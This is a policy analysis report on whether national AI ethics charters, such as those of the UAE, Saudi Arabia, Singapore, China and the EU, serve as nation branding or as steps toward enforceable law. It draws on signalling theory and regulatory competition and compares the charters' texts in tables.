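# National AI ethics charters as tools of branding and investment competition

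## What national AI ethics charters are and why they are called branding

A national AI ethics charter is a document that a government issues or endorses and that sets out principles for developing and using artificial intelligence. This report uses "charter" for all such documents, including those titled principles, guidelines or model framework. In July 2024 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) issued *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The charter opens with a statement that the country "strives to establish itself as a global leader" in supervising AI and using it ethically. It then lists twelve short principles, including safety, data privacy and human oversight. It sets no penalty for ignoring them and mentions no public body that would check compliance.

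The charter also ties itself to an older government plan, the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. That plan's first objective is to build a reputation as an AI destination, and the first item under it is a "UAI Brand". According to a summary by ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, the brand should attract AI talent and business from abroad and includes a seal of approval for high-quality, ethical AI companies. The government's own strategy therefore supports the suspicion that ethics serves as advertising, because it places an ethics label under the goal of building a reputation.

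### Soft law, binding rules and what lies between

Lawyers call a text like the UAE charter soft law, meaning that it sets out expectations no public authority directly enforces. The standard example is the AI Principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income states, adopted in 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of an Arizona State University review of such programmes, argues that soft law suits AI because any organisation can start or amend a programme quickly, while the technology changes faster than legislatures can act. It adds that a programme can prepare the way for regulation, supplement it or replace it. But it also warns that, because compliance is voluntary, a programme without incentives and some means of showing compliance may never be put into practice.

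A binding rule is a law or regulation that creates a legal duty. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, imposes extra duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). Soft law lacks this legal force, but its wording can be identical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU took the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding text.

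AI governance still relies mostly on soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews each provision on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, none of them home to a frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. The figure covers only general-purpose models, not other regulated systems such as software that sorts job applications, but it shows that a government can cover much of a subject on paper without obliging anyone to act.

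There are many stages between a charter and a working regulator, so it helps to distinguish implementation from enforcement. Implementation means any later act that puts a charter into practice, such as a testing tool, a certificate or a law. For example, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued an ethical framework for the use of data in 2018, with two assessment models attached, and by 2019 the territory's monetary authority was encouraging banks to adopt it. A bank that ignored the encouragement broke no rule. Enforcement means that a public body checks compliance and can impose a consequence, as a European data protection authority does when it investigates a company's use of personal data and fines it.

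Nation branding is a government's deliberate effort to shape how foreigners see the country, often to attract investment, talent or influence. The UAE's plan is an open example, and countries outside the Gulf do it too. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) observed in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* that the United Kingdom, Canada and Denmark had chosen niches such as ethical AI partly to help their national branding.

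Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to gain reputation or avoid regulation without any change in conduct. Critics mostly accused companies of it. A chapter in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes firms that clean up their reputations by talking about AI "ethics", a word that leaves out the politics of their products. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) gives the example of the Partnership on AI, an association whose members, including Amazon, Google and IBM, can point to their membership whenever legislators show an interest in regulating them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) extended the worry to states, warning that principles without legal force may be mere "window dressing" while governments and companies carry on with unethical uses.

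Branding and ethics washing are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A government that advertises a high standard and keeps to it is branding without washing. Showing that a charter is branding requires evidence of what the government wanted, while showing that it is washing also requires evidence of what the government, or the companies under it, did afterward.

### From the first wave to 2026

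National AI strategies came before most of the ethics documents. Canada published what many regard as the first such strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. The UAE announced one in October 2017, according to the OECD's entry on the *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). These strategies dealt mainly with research, skills and industry, and less with ethics.

The first wave of ethics texts came in 2018 and 2019. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI. The OECD adopted its principles, and in June 2019 ministers of the G20 group of major economies agreed on a non-binding set derived from them. This brought in China and Russia, which are not OECD members. A Beijing research institute published the Beijing AI Principles with the backing of China's science ministry. Australia put eight draft principles out for comment.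 In June 2019, Daly and colleagues found that almost none of the documents they had considered were legally binding. The one exception they found was an American executive order of February 2019, which directed only federal agencies.

Strategies then spread well beyond the rich countries. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 49 countries with a national AI strategy at the end of 2020 and 95 at the end of 2025. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024, and the UAE charter and an African Union continental strategy followed in July. These were soft law, but the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive binding law on AI, became law the same year. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue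 on governing it, neither of which binds any state.

Governments and other organisations still publish AI ethics charters. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the voluntary Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III convened with AI companies. The principles are not a state document, and the foundation disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Four days later the UAE moved from principles towards law with a new federal decree-law on the use of AI by federal bodies. It requires a human to review decisions and recommendations that an AI system generates, and bars any system from taking over an authority's power to decide (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026).

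### Three claims that often travel together

Calling national AI ethics charters "just branding" can mean at least three things: that governments write them for the sake of reputation, that they work as advertising and attract capital, or that a government which writes a charter for reputation will enforce it less. Someone can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the evidence for each comes from different sources.

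The claim that charters serve a country's reputation is the easiest to support, because governments say so themselves. Schiff and colleagues quote India's strategy, whose drafters noted that the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China had already published theirs and concluded that India should "take the plunge" to establish a leadership role. Mexico's drafters took pride in being the first in Latin America to join an "elite club". Of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 59 include the goal of becoming an AI leader and 68 include the principle of ethical AI use, so most include both. Fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation or regulation. The sample leaves out strategies not available in English, and a strategy is broader than a charter.

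The texts of the charters cannot show how much the wish for reputation influenced them. Schiff and colleagues sort the motives behind ethics documents into six: promoting social benefit, gaining competitive advantage, planning change inside the organisation, influencing the world outside it, signalling responsibility and signalling leadership. A government can want to look like a leader and also want safe hospital software, so a sentence about leadership in a charter's opening paragraph does not prove that the rest is insincere.

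A government's intention to attract investors with an ethics charter does not show that the charter attracts them. Investors may never read it. In *Leveraging AI as a Soft Power in the GCC*, Al-Dawoodi attributes the Gulf states' emergence as a centre for AI to state investment funds, data centres, chip purchases, start-up funding and long-term visas for technology workers, and gives ethics charters no role. Charters might even deter investment. Daly and colleagues thought that smaller countries might draw attention and investment by taking on less ethical projects, and that developers might move their work to places with laxer standards. If some investors are looking for loose rules, a strict charter that they took seriously would put them off.

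The enforcement claim matters most for policy and is the hardest to show. It resembles Hagendorff's argument that when companies write their own guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and so discourage binding law. That argument does not transfer directly to states, because a government that publishes a charter is also the body that would propose the law. For governments, the claim needs another mechanism, and the obvious candidate is fear of frightening away the investors the charter was supposed to impress. That is plausible but hard to observe.

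A charter can lack penalties for reasons unrelated to a country's image. The country may have few inspectors, or hardly any AI developers to inspect. Its officials may think the technology too unsettled to legislate for, or may be waiting to copy a larger neighbour's law. To attribute weak enforcement to branding, an analyst has to know that the branding motive was strong and what the government would have done without it. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic method for inferring motives even from the documents they studied, and warn that the stated motives may differ from the real ones.

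Timing also makes it harder to tell whether a charter is only branding, because a charter can be an early draft of a law. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) described ethics principles as playing a fundamental role in how EU and American regulation was developing. The UAE issued its decree-law on federal bodies 29 months after its charter, so an observer in the summer of 2025, when the charter was a year old, would have found no such law. Reputation might even push a country towards enforcement, since one that has advertised its ethics has more to lose from a scandal. Theories of signalling treat this possibility in detail.

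The claim would have more direct support if a government dropped or softened a planned penalty and cited investors' opinions as its reason. It would also have more direct support if, among countries with similar regulators and industries, those that advertised their ethics most enforced least. Critics most often cite the absence of fines, but that alone does not help distinguish between the explanations.

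### A scale for what follows a charter

Since motives are hard to observe, it helps to record separately what a government has done. The following five-step scale will be applied to the Gulf states, Singapore, China and the EU.

1. Text only: the government has published principles and has done nothing further to apply them. The UAE charter, taken by itself, is an example.
2. Voluntary tool or certificate: companies can test a system against the principles or earn a label, and those that decline break no law. The ethical seal in the UAE's strategy belongs here.
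3. Rule binding the state's own bodies: ministries and agencies have a legal duty, and private companies have none. The UAE decree-law of December 2026 is of this kind.
4. Rule binding companies: private developers or users of AI have a legal duty, as under the EU's AI Act.
5. Penalties actually applied: a public body has found a breach and imposed a consequence, such as a fine.

The steps measure legal force, not breadth. A law on a single kind of system ranks above a voluntary scheme that covers every industry, so a rule's place on the scale means little without a note of what it covers. Governments can also skip steps, or reach a high one without going through a charter. A regulator may well fine an AI company under an older data protection law, for instance, but it would have had that power without any AI principles.

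## Why a state would publish a charter, and when it would enforce it

A government knows much better than any outsider how it will treat AI companies in five years. Investors, citizens and other governments have to guess, and a charter is one way to influence their guesses. It should influence them less if a government with no intention of acting on the charter could have published the same text just as easily.

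Economists treat this as a signalling problem. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring, but can see how much schooling the applicant has. Schooling helps them tell applicants apart only if less productive applicants need more money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needed the same, everyone would get the same amount of schooling and employers would learn nothing from it.

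His numerical example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 for the employer and the other producing 2. An amount of schooling *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers skip school when 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones attend when 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, so the employers' beliefs about who is more productive turn out to be right. Schooling in this example makes nobody more productive, and it informs employers only because the more productive workers are the ones who choose it.

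A costly signal is an act that convinces others because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. The wording of a charter is not a costly signal, because twelve short principles like those of the UAE are about as easy to draft whether or not the government means to apply them.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to relations between states and distinguished two ways a leader can make a promise or threat believable. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front for something, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to be punished later if they back down, usually by voters or other domestic audiences. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war, and they do not bluff with either kind of signal.

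Sinking costs and tying hands both have counterparts in AI policy. A government sinks costs when it builds a public laboratory for testing AI systems or trains inspectors. It ties its hands when it passes a law that lets a rejected job applicant sue a software company or a ministry. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classed licensing requirements and test facilities as sunk costs and governments' own policy statements as tying hands.

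It is generous to classify charters as commitments that tie a government's hands. A public statement does that only if a press, court or opposition is free to challenge the government and can penalize it for breaking its promise. The promise must also be precise enough for others to show that it was broken. Few people could show that a ministry had violated a commitment to "fair" AI, but they could easily check whether it had published a promised register of every automated system in the welfare office.

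Spending money on a charter may not make it more credible. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like a regulator's yearly budget. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments concerned signals between states in foreign policy, so applying them to investors is a guess. If investors react in the same way, the small sunk costs of a launch conference and a website add nothing to the charter's credibility. Quek also points out that a sender may fail to pay later instalments. A finance ministry, for example, can quietly cut a regulator's budget.

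### An illustrative example

As a hypothetical example, suppose investors would put an extra 100 into a state they believed would enforce its AI rules. They know that 30 percent of states would do so, but not which ones. Publishing a charter costs any state 1, so every state publishes one. The charters therefore don't help investors tell the states apart, and investors value each one at 30 percent of 100, or 30.

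In this example, accepting an enforceable duty, meaning a rule backed by an inspector and a fine, costs a committed state 40 because it already planned to do most of the work. It costs an uncommitted state 130 because that state would have to restrain its own ministries or fine companies it wants to protect. If investors pay 100 to any state that accepts the duty, the committed state gains 60. The uncommitted state would lose 30, so it declines, and investors now pay nothing for a charter without an enforceable duty.

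| What the state does | Committed state | Uncommitted state |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a text when every state does | 30 − 1 = 29 | 30 − 1 = 29 |
| Accepts an enforceable duty and gets the full premium | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 130 = −30 |
| Publishes a text and attracts investors who want light rules | 70 − 1 = 69 | 70 − 1 = 69 |

The last row adds a second group of investors, who will pay 70 for light rules. The committed state now earns 60 by enforcing its charter and 69 by not enforcing it, even if the first group of investors then pays it nothing. It therefore leaves the charter unenforced too, as it would for any offer above 61 from the second group.

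In the last row, a government that sincerely prefers enforcement gives it up for a difference of 9, and so behaves exactly like one that never cared. The absence of fines under a charter therefore does not show that the government lied about its values.

The choice also depends on the share of committed states. If investors thought that 70 percent of states would enforce, a bare text would be worth 70, and a committed state would net 69 from it, again more than the 60 it gets by accepting the duty. Any share above 61 percent gives this result. Countries that outsiders already trust therefore have less to gain from accepting the duty, and the pressure to prove commitment should fall mostly on governments with a poor or unknown reputation. Spence noticed a related effect in the job market, where signalling can leave even the more productive workers worse off than if no signal existed.

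The argument depends on an enforceable duty costing a sincere government 40 and a cynical one 130, but real governments may not fit this pattern. A sincere government in a poor country may have no inspectors and face a cost of 130, while a cynical one in a rich country has a large civil service and faces a cost of 40. Spence made the same reservation about schooling, whose cost can track one kind of ability and not another. Investors might then learn from an enforceable duty which states are well administered, but little about which are sincere. They may not mind, but citizens who want to know whether their government means what it says have more reason to.

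A commitment can also be too easy or too demanding to show that a state is reliable. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modelled a state that takes on a burden to join an international body, after which a partner decides whether to cooperate with it and the state decides whether to keep its word. When joining requires little, unreliable states join alongside reliable ones and sometimes cheat. When it requires a moderate amount, only reliable states join, and when it requires a great deal, even they stay out. Endorsing non-binding international AI principles requires relatively little. As an example of states being rewarded only for demanding commitments, Martin cites a study of investment treaties by Yoram Haftel, which found that foreign investment responded to treaties both sides had ratified but not to those they had only signed.

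### Reputation and conduct

Simon Anholt, the British policy adviser who introduced the idea of a "nation brand" in the 1990s, later opposed much of what governments did with it. He argued that people judge a country by what it does and makes over many years, and hardly at all by what it announces. Since 2005 he has run an international survey of countries' images. Its scores change slowly, and he reported finding no link between what governments spent on branding campaigns and changes in their countries' images.

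Anholt's argument fits Spence's model, since acts usually take resources and slogans do not. If he is right, a charter that isn't backed by action is poor advertising as well as poor regulation, and even a government that cared only about its reputation would have a reason to enforce one. But his survey asks the general public, who know little about any country's AI policy, while a charter has a much smaller audience of officials, technology executives and fund managers. They might change their opinion of a country faster than the public does, or they might ignore the charter and consider electricity prices and tax rates instead.

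He also allowed for what he called symbolic actions, which are real policies that a government chooses partly because the world will notice them. For example, a government might pass its region's first AI law partly as branding, but the law would still change what companies must do.

### Competing for business with looser or stricter rules

The case of investors who pay 70 for light rules is part of an older debate about regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract business from one another. The usual American example is company law. A firm can register in any state, wherever it does business, and a large share of big companies choose Delaware. William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that states were loosening their rules to please managers. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that shareholders would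 pay less for companies registered where managers could cheat them, so competition should reward good rules.

Which side is right depends on who bears the harm that loose rules allow. In Winter's argument, investors bear it, so they demand protection. But much of the harm from AI falls on other people. If a recruitment tool screens out older applicants, the applicants lose, but the tool's investors may not unless a law makes them. Competition would therefore probably weaken rules against discrimination. It might strengthen rules on data security, since a company that stores its clients' records in a country cares whether anyone can steal them. A state whose charter covers both subjects might enforce the data security rules and neglect the rules against discrimination.

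Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after that state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers had to meet the limits to sell in a large market, and then had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU sets rules for much of the world without international agreements, because companies adopt its standards everywhere. In her account, this requires a large market, competent regulators, and politicians who want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, such as European consumers, rather than capital, which can. And it must be cheaper for a company to sell one version of its product everywhere than to make a separate version for countries with looser rules. Foreign governments may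 then copy the rules into their own law, often because exporters that already comply want their domestic rivals to do the same.

Most states that publish charters cannot produce a Brussels effect. They compete for data centres, start-ups and engineers, all of which can go elsewhere, and a government with a small market has little to withhold from a company that objects to its rules.

The effect can still reduce what these governments gain by being lax. Suppose the companies that would have paid 70 for light rules also sell in Europe and must meet European rules anyway. Light rules at home now save them less, so they might pay only 40. In the example, the committed state goes back to enforcing, because 60 is more than 39. Enforcement may also cost it less, since the companies it inspects already keep the necessary records.

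How far this applies to AI is uncertain because of Bradford's last condition. Duties on training a large model are hard to confine to one region, since each training run is expensive and developers do not want to do it twice. Duties on a particular use are easier to split, since a company can switch on human review for hiring decisions in France but not in countries that do not require it. It can also delay a product in Europe and sell it elsewhere.

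### The charge of ethics washing

The theories so far treat an unenforced charter as a signal that failed or took little effort to send. The ethics-washing argument adds that such a charter does damage. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments turn to ethics when they want to avoid law, and that they can choose whichever of the many sets of principles suits what they already do. He proposed minimum conditions for taking ethical frameworks seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear explanation of how the commitments relate to existing law.

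Writers who make the charge of washing do not all apply the same test. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. By that test, any charter published before the agency that will apply it exists would count as washing, even if the government is sincerely drafting the law. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) applies the word to ethics research that distracts from unethical uses of AI, so a charter would count only if it distracted from such a use. Both tests were written with companies or researchers in mind, which may be why neither allows for a publisher that can later turn its pledge into law.

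In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticized both companies that use ethics as public relations and critics who respond by dismissing all talk of ethics as public relations. She argued that both groups treat ethics as a tool, and she defended moral philosophy as a way to examine what institutions do, including whether a set of principles deserves any respect. Her argument suggests reading a national charter and asking what each principle would forbid before dismissing it as public relations.

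A determined critic can accuse any charter of ethics washing, whether because it is vague or because its detail makes it more convincing. To make the charge testable, critics would have to show that some law arrived later, or in a weaker form, because the charter existed. The evidence would come from the conduct of legislators and lobbyists, such as ministers answering demands for a law by pointing to the charter.

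### Empty promises, and whether they bind later

The sociology paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains unenforced policies without assuming that anyone is cynical. It argues that schools, hospitals and public agencies often adopt a policy because respectable organisations have one. The policy brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work, but applying it strictly would disrupt the work and expose how little the policy has to do with it. So organisations practise decoupling, keeping the formal policy while daily practice goes on unchanged.

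Meyer and Rowan's "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) describes how decoupling works inside an organization. Managers leave goals vague and delegate difficult decisions to professionals. They avoid collecting figures on results, so a hospital might count the patients it treats but not the patients it cures. Inspections become ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also prefer to accept credentials at face value, because that is less trouble than checking. Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to measure, and the fairness of a country's AI is very hard to measure.

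On this account, a government may publish a charter simply because its neighbours have, as India's strategy came close to admitting, and attracting investors need not be a motive. Meyer and Rowan also denied that decoupling is necessarily fraudulent. Staff who have publicly committed to a policy often make things work informally, so an official might quietly turn down a bad facial-recognition contract because of the charter.

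A more optimistic view is that empty promises gain force over time. The best evidence comes from human rights treaties, where researchers have decades of data. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International to score each state each year from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression). They then tested whether the score was associated with how many of six core UN treaties the state had ratified, and with the number of international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for income, trade, democracy, population and the previous year's score.

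In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's main model, ratifying more human rights treaties was associated with slightly worse conduct, and the pattern held for most of the treaties individually. They suggested that ratification can make a government look respectable and so harder to criticise. Links to international organisations were associated with better conduct. Activists could cite treaty norms against governments that had never meant to follow them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this combination a "paradox of empty promises".

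The evidence for the harmful half of the paradox, that ratifying a treaty makes governments worse, is weaker than the title suggests. After allowing for differences between years, the estimated effect of the treaty stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis could not separate governments that became worse because they had ratified from those that were already getting worse.

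Christopher Fariss then challenged the measure itself, arguing in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. Because states kept ratifying treaties over the same period, unchanged conduct would look like decline after ratification. Once he corrected for the stricter standard, ratification was associated with better conduct. That still does not prove that treaties work. As The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, noted of similar findings on the UN torture convention, governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify, or the treaty may have an effect, or both. Martin cites a comparable finding by Jana von Stein on an International Monetary Fund currency rule, that the states accepting it were mostly those that would have complied anyway.

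Charters are weaker than these treaties because they are not binding law and have no UN committee to collect reports on compliance. The evidence that even treaties change conduct is mixed. The more hopeful finding, on links to outside organisations, might also apply to charters, but only where people are able to quote them to the government. A charter has a much better chance of becoming a nuisance to the government that wrote it in a country with active consumer groups and privacy campaigners than in one that restricts such groups.

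### What to look for

The public record should look different if charters are only branding than if they are a first step towards law.

| Evidence | If the charter is only branding | If it is a first step towards law |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | At an investment conference or international summit | With a consultation or a timetable for legislation |
| What follows first | Things a government can display, such as seals, awards and partnerships | Definitions, guidance to regulators, draft bills |
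| Whom the rules bind | Anyone except the companies the state is trying to attract | Those companies as well |
| The charter's terms | Absent from later binding rules | Present in binding rules, with a duty attached |

A launch at a conference is the weakest evidence that a charter is mainly branding, because ministers also announce serious laws at conferences, where journalists are present. Follow-up work that a government can show off is only slightly better evidence. A testing tool, for example, can be both good publicity and a useful step, so a reader has to check whether anyone uses it and whether a bad result has consequences.

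The scope of the rules is better evidence, because the worked example predicts it. A government that wants the premium for light rules can regulate its own ministries at little cost to foreign investors, and can fine small domestic firms at hardly more. The example predicts that it will stop where the investors it is courting would have to pay. The UAE's decree-law of December 2026, which covers federal bodies, fits that pattern, but it also fits a government that is cautiously trying a rule on itself before imposing it on others. Only the next few years can show which explanation is right. A penalty against a large foreign investor would be strong evidence against the branding account.

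Shared terms such as transparency, fairness and human oversight are weak evidence that a charter shaped a law, because they occur in nearly every charter and nearly every AI law. A country may also have taken the wording of its law from the EU. Better evidence would be an unusual phrase or category that appears first in the charter and then in the statute, or drafting notes in which officials cite the charter as their starting point.

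A decoupled charter should come with figures on activity, such as officials trained or companies signed up, but none on outcomes, such as systems withdrawn or complaints upheld. If the more optimistic view is right and promises bind later, the charter should start to appear in places its drafters did not plan, such as court filings, newspaper investigations or trade union complaints.

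## What the charters say: the texts compared

Some signs of branding are visible on the day a government publishes a charter, including where it is launched, whom its rules address, and which verbs it uses. An inspector can check compliance with "companies must test their systems" but not with "the country aims to promote safety."

The Gulf states have published very different kinds of texts. The UAE Government's charter of July 2024 has five pages. Its Saudi counterpart, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (AI Ethics Principles, 2023) from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), has more than forty. Both countries belong to the six-state Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), whose ministerial committee for e-government issued a joint guide to AI ethics. In *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) announced that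 the country, also a GCC member, had adopted the guide.

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, describes the framework as a voluntary guide for companies. A version for generative AI, which produces text and images, followed in 2024. In January 2026 the digital ministry (MDDI) presented one for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making a payment (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

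An expert committee that the Chinese government had created in February 2019 issued eight Governance Principles that June, according to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019). The same committee issued a set of Ethical Norms in September 2021. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019.

The table compares these nine texts, counting Singapore's 2019 and 2020 editions as one. Words in quotation marks come from the texts or their issuers' announcements.

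| Charter and issuer | Declared purpose | Addressees | Length | Duties or aims | Responsible body; complaints; sanction | Launch | Leadership, competitiveness, investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE charter (2024), government AI office | Protect "the rights of the UAE community" | Nobody in particular | 5 pages, 12 principles | Aims; no "must" | No body; no complaint route; no sanction | Announcement in Dubai | "Global leader"; "competitiveness" |
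| Saudi AI Ethics Principles (2023), SDAIA | Economic growth; less risk; responsible use | Everyone who develops or adopts AI | Over 40 pages, 7 principles | Many duties, some bans | SDAIA, for those that register; complaints to the organisation; no sanction | Draft during an AI summit in Riyadh, 2022 | Economic growth |
| GCC ethics guide, ministers for e-government | Respect for human dignity, Islamic principles and Gulf identity | Users of AI in the Gulf states | 4 pillars | Values | None in Bahrain's announcement | Adoption in Bahrain, July 2025 | Bahrain's "competitiveness" and regional "leadership" |
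| Singapore Model Framework (2019, 2020), privacy and media regulators | Trust in AI | Private organisations that deploy AI | About 60 pages in 2020, 2 principles | Recommendations | The company itself; company feedback channels; no sanction | Davos, both editions | "Global hub", in the national AI strategy |
| Singapore generative AI framework (2024), media regulator | "A trusted AI ecosystem" | Developers, companies, policymakers | 9 dimensions | Recommendations | No single body; incident reports; no sanction | Draft for foreign comment, then a Singapore conference | "International efforts" |
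| Singapore AI agents framework (2026), media regulator | "Reliable and safe" agents | Organisations that deploy agents | 4 dimensions | Recommendations | The company itself; no complaint route among the dimensions; no sanction | Davos | "First in the world" |
| China Governance Principles (2019), expert committee | "Healthy development"; "controllable" AI | "Various parties" to AI development | About 2 pages, 8 principles | "Should", with some prohibitions | No body; no complaint route; no sanction | Online, in Chinese and English | No claim to lead |
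| China Ethical Norms (2021), same committee | Ethics throughout the life of an AI system | Managers, researchers, suppliers, users | 25 articles | Requirements and prohibitions | No body; user feedback; no sanction | Beijing | None among its 6 principles |
| EU Ethics Guidelines (2019), expert group | "Trustworthy AI" | Everyone who builds, uses or feels the effects of AI | About 40 pages, 7 requirements | "Should", with a checklist | No body; advice to offer redress; no sanction | Brussels, after a consultation | "Global leader"; "responsible competitiveness" |

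The GCC row is less certain than the others because it relies on Bahrain's announcement, which summarises the guide in a few sentences and could easily have left out a complaint route.

### Duties without penalties

None of the nine texts sets a penalty, but they differ in how much a company would have to do to follow them.

The English text of the UAE charter gives a software company little guidance on what to do differently. It never uses the word "must", and "should" occurs once, in the principle on technological excellence: "AI should be a beacon of innovation". In seven of the twelve principles, the UAE is the subject of a sentence, followed by verbs such as "aims", "seeks" and "adopts". On safety, the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks".

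The UAE already had a more practical text when officials drafted the charter. *AI Ethics*, which the AI minister's office (MOCAI) published in 2022, has more than forty pages and follows each principle with guidelines. The officials chose to write something much shorter, which is easier to advertise and easier for the public to read.

SDAIA's principles contain dozens of duties. They apply to every public or private organisation and every individual that develops or adopts AI. Developers must keep sensitive personal data out of a model's inputs or justify including it. Each organisation must appoint people, including a compliance officer, to run its ethics work, and its head approves an annual ethics report.

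SDAIA also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Spam filters and similar systems face no restrictions. Limited-risk systems have to follow the principles. High-risk systems must also undergo what Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023), a legal news item, translates as "pre- and post-conformity assessments". SDAIA does not permit systems at the highest level, such as those that exploit children or score people on their social behaviour. Lexis notes that the section on risk was new in the final version, so SDAIA made the text more specific after consulting the public on a draft.

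These duties are weaker than they look, because SDAIA measures compliance through a voluntary register. Organisations that join can earn badges for the maturity of their practices, and the authority may recommend improvements, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. The text names no outside body to carry out the high-risk assessments and gives nobody the power to take a forbidden system off the market. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law*, a reference work for lawyers, calls the principles the country's "first AI legal framework", which overstates their legal force. On the five-step scale, the principles are a text with a plan for a voluntary certificate.

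SDAIA does have legal grounds to go further. It cites a cabinet decision that lets it set AI standards for government and private bodies and monitor their compliance. A foreign investor might expect inspections after reading only the duties, but would expect none after reading only the compliance section.

SDAIA also borrowed visibly from the law that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The four risk levels, the spam filter example and the ban on social scoring all match, and the wording about distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause "physical or psychological" harm is nearly the same. The European proposal backed these categories with regulators and fines, which SDAIA left out. An appendix on tools lists Singapore's Veritas toolkit for checking fairness alongside products from Google and Microsoft.

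Singapore's frameworks contain only recommendations, but a manager could apply them more easily than the Saudi principles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Model Framework advises companies to assign clear responsibility for each AI system and record where their data came from. It also recommends that they tell customers when AI is in use and give them a way to have a decision reviewed. A company can tell whether it has done these things. However, the framework covers only the deployment of AI, not its development, and it excludes the government, which follows internal guidelines.

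A practical text is no proof that branding played no part. Singapore wants companies as its audience, and companies like documents they can use.

The Chinese principles of 2019 are closer to the UAE's in length and to the Saudi text in tone. In the English translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*Translation*, 2019), the "various parties related to AI development should adhere" to them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls the principles "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. The principles forbid the theft of personal data and the use of AI for crime, but both were already illegal. They also call for "an AI accountability mechanism" without assigning anyone to build it.

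The principles may sound firmer in Chinese than in English. The word translated as "should" is a shorter form of *yingdang*, which Chinese statutes use to impose binding duties. However, the committee that wrote the principles had no power to punish anyone.

The 2021 Ethical Norms are more specific about who should act. According to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, the norms separate the management of AI from its research, supply and use. Suppliers, for instance, should check quality and prepare for emergencies.

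The EU's expert group also wrote "should" almost everywhere, and invited organisations to adopt its guidelines voluntarily. But it turned its seven requirements into a long list of questions that companies could use to test their own systems. It also stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation, which directly answers Hagendorff's worry about self-governance. No other text in the table has as plain a disclaimer.

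### Ambition among the principles

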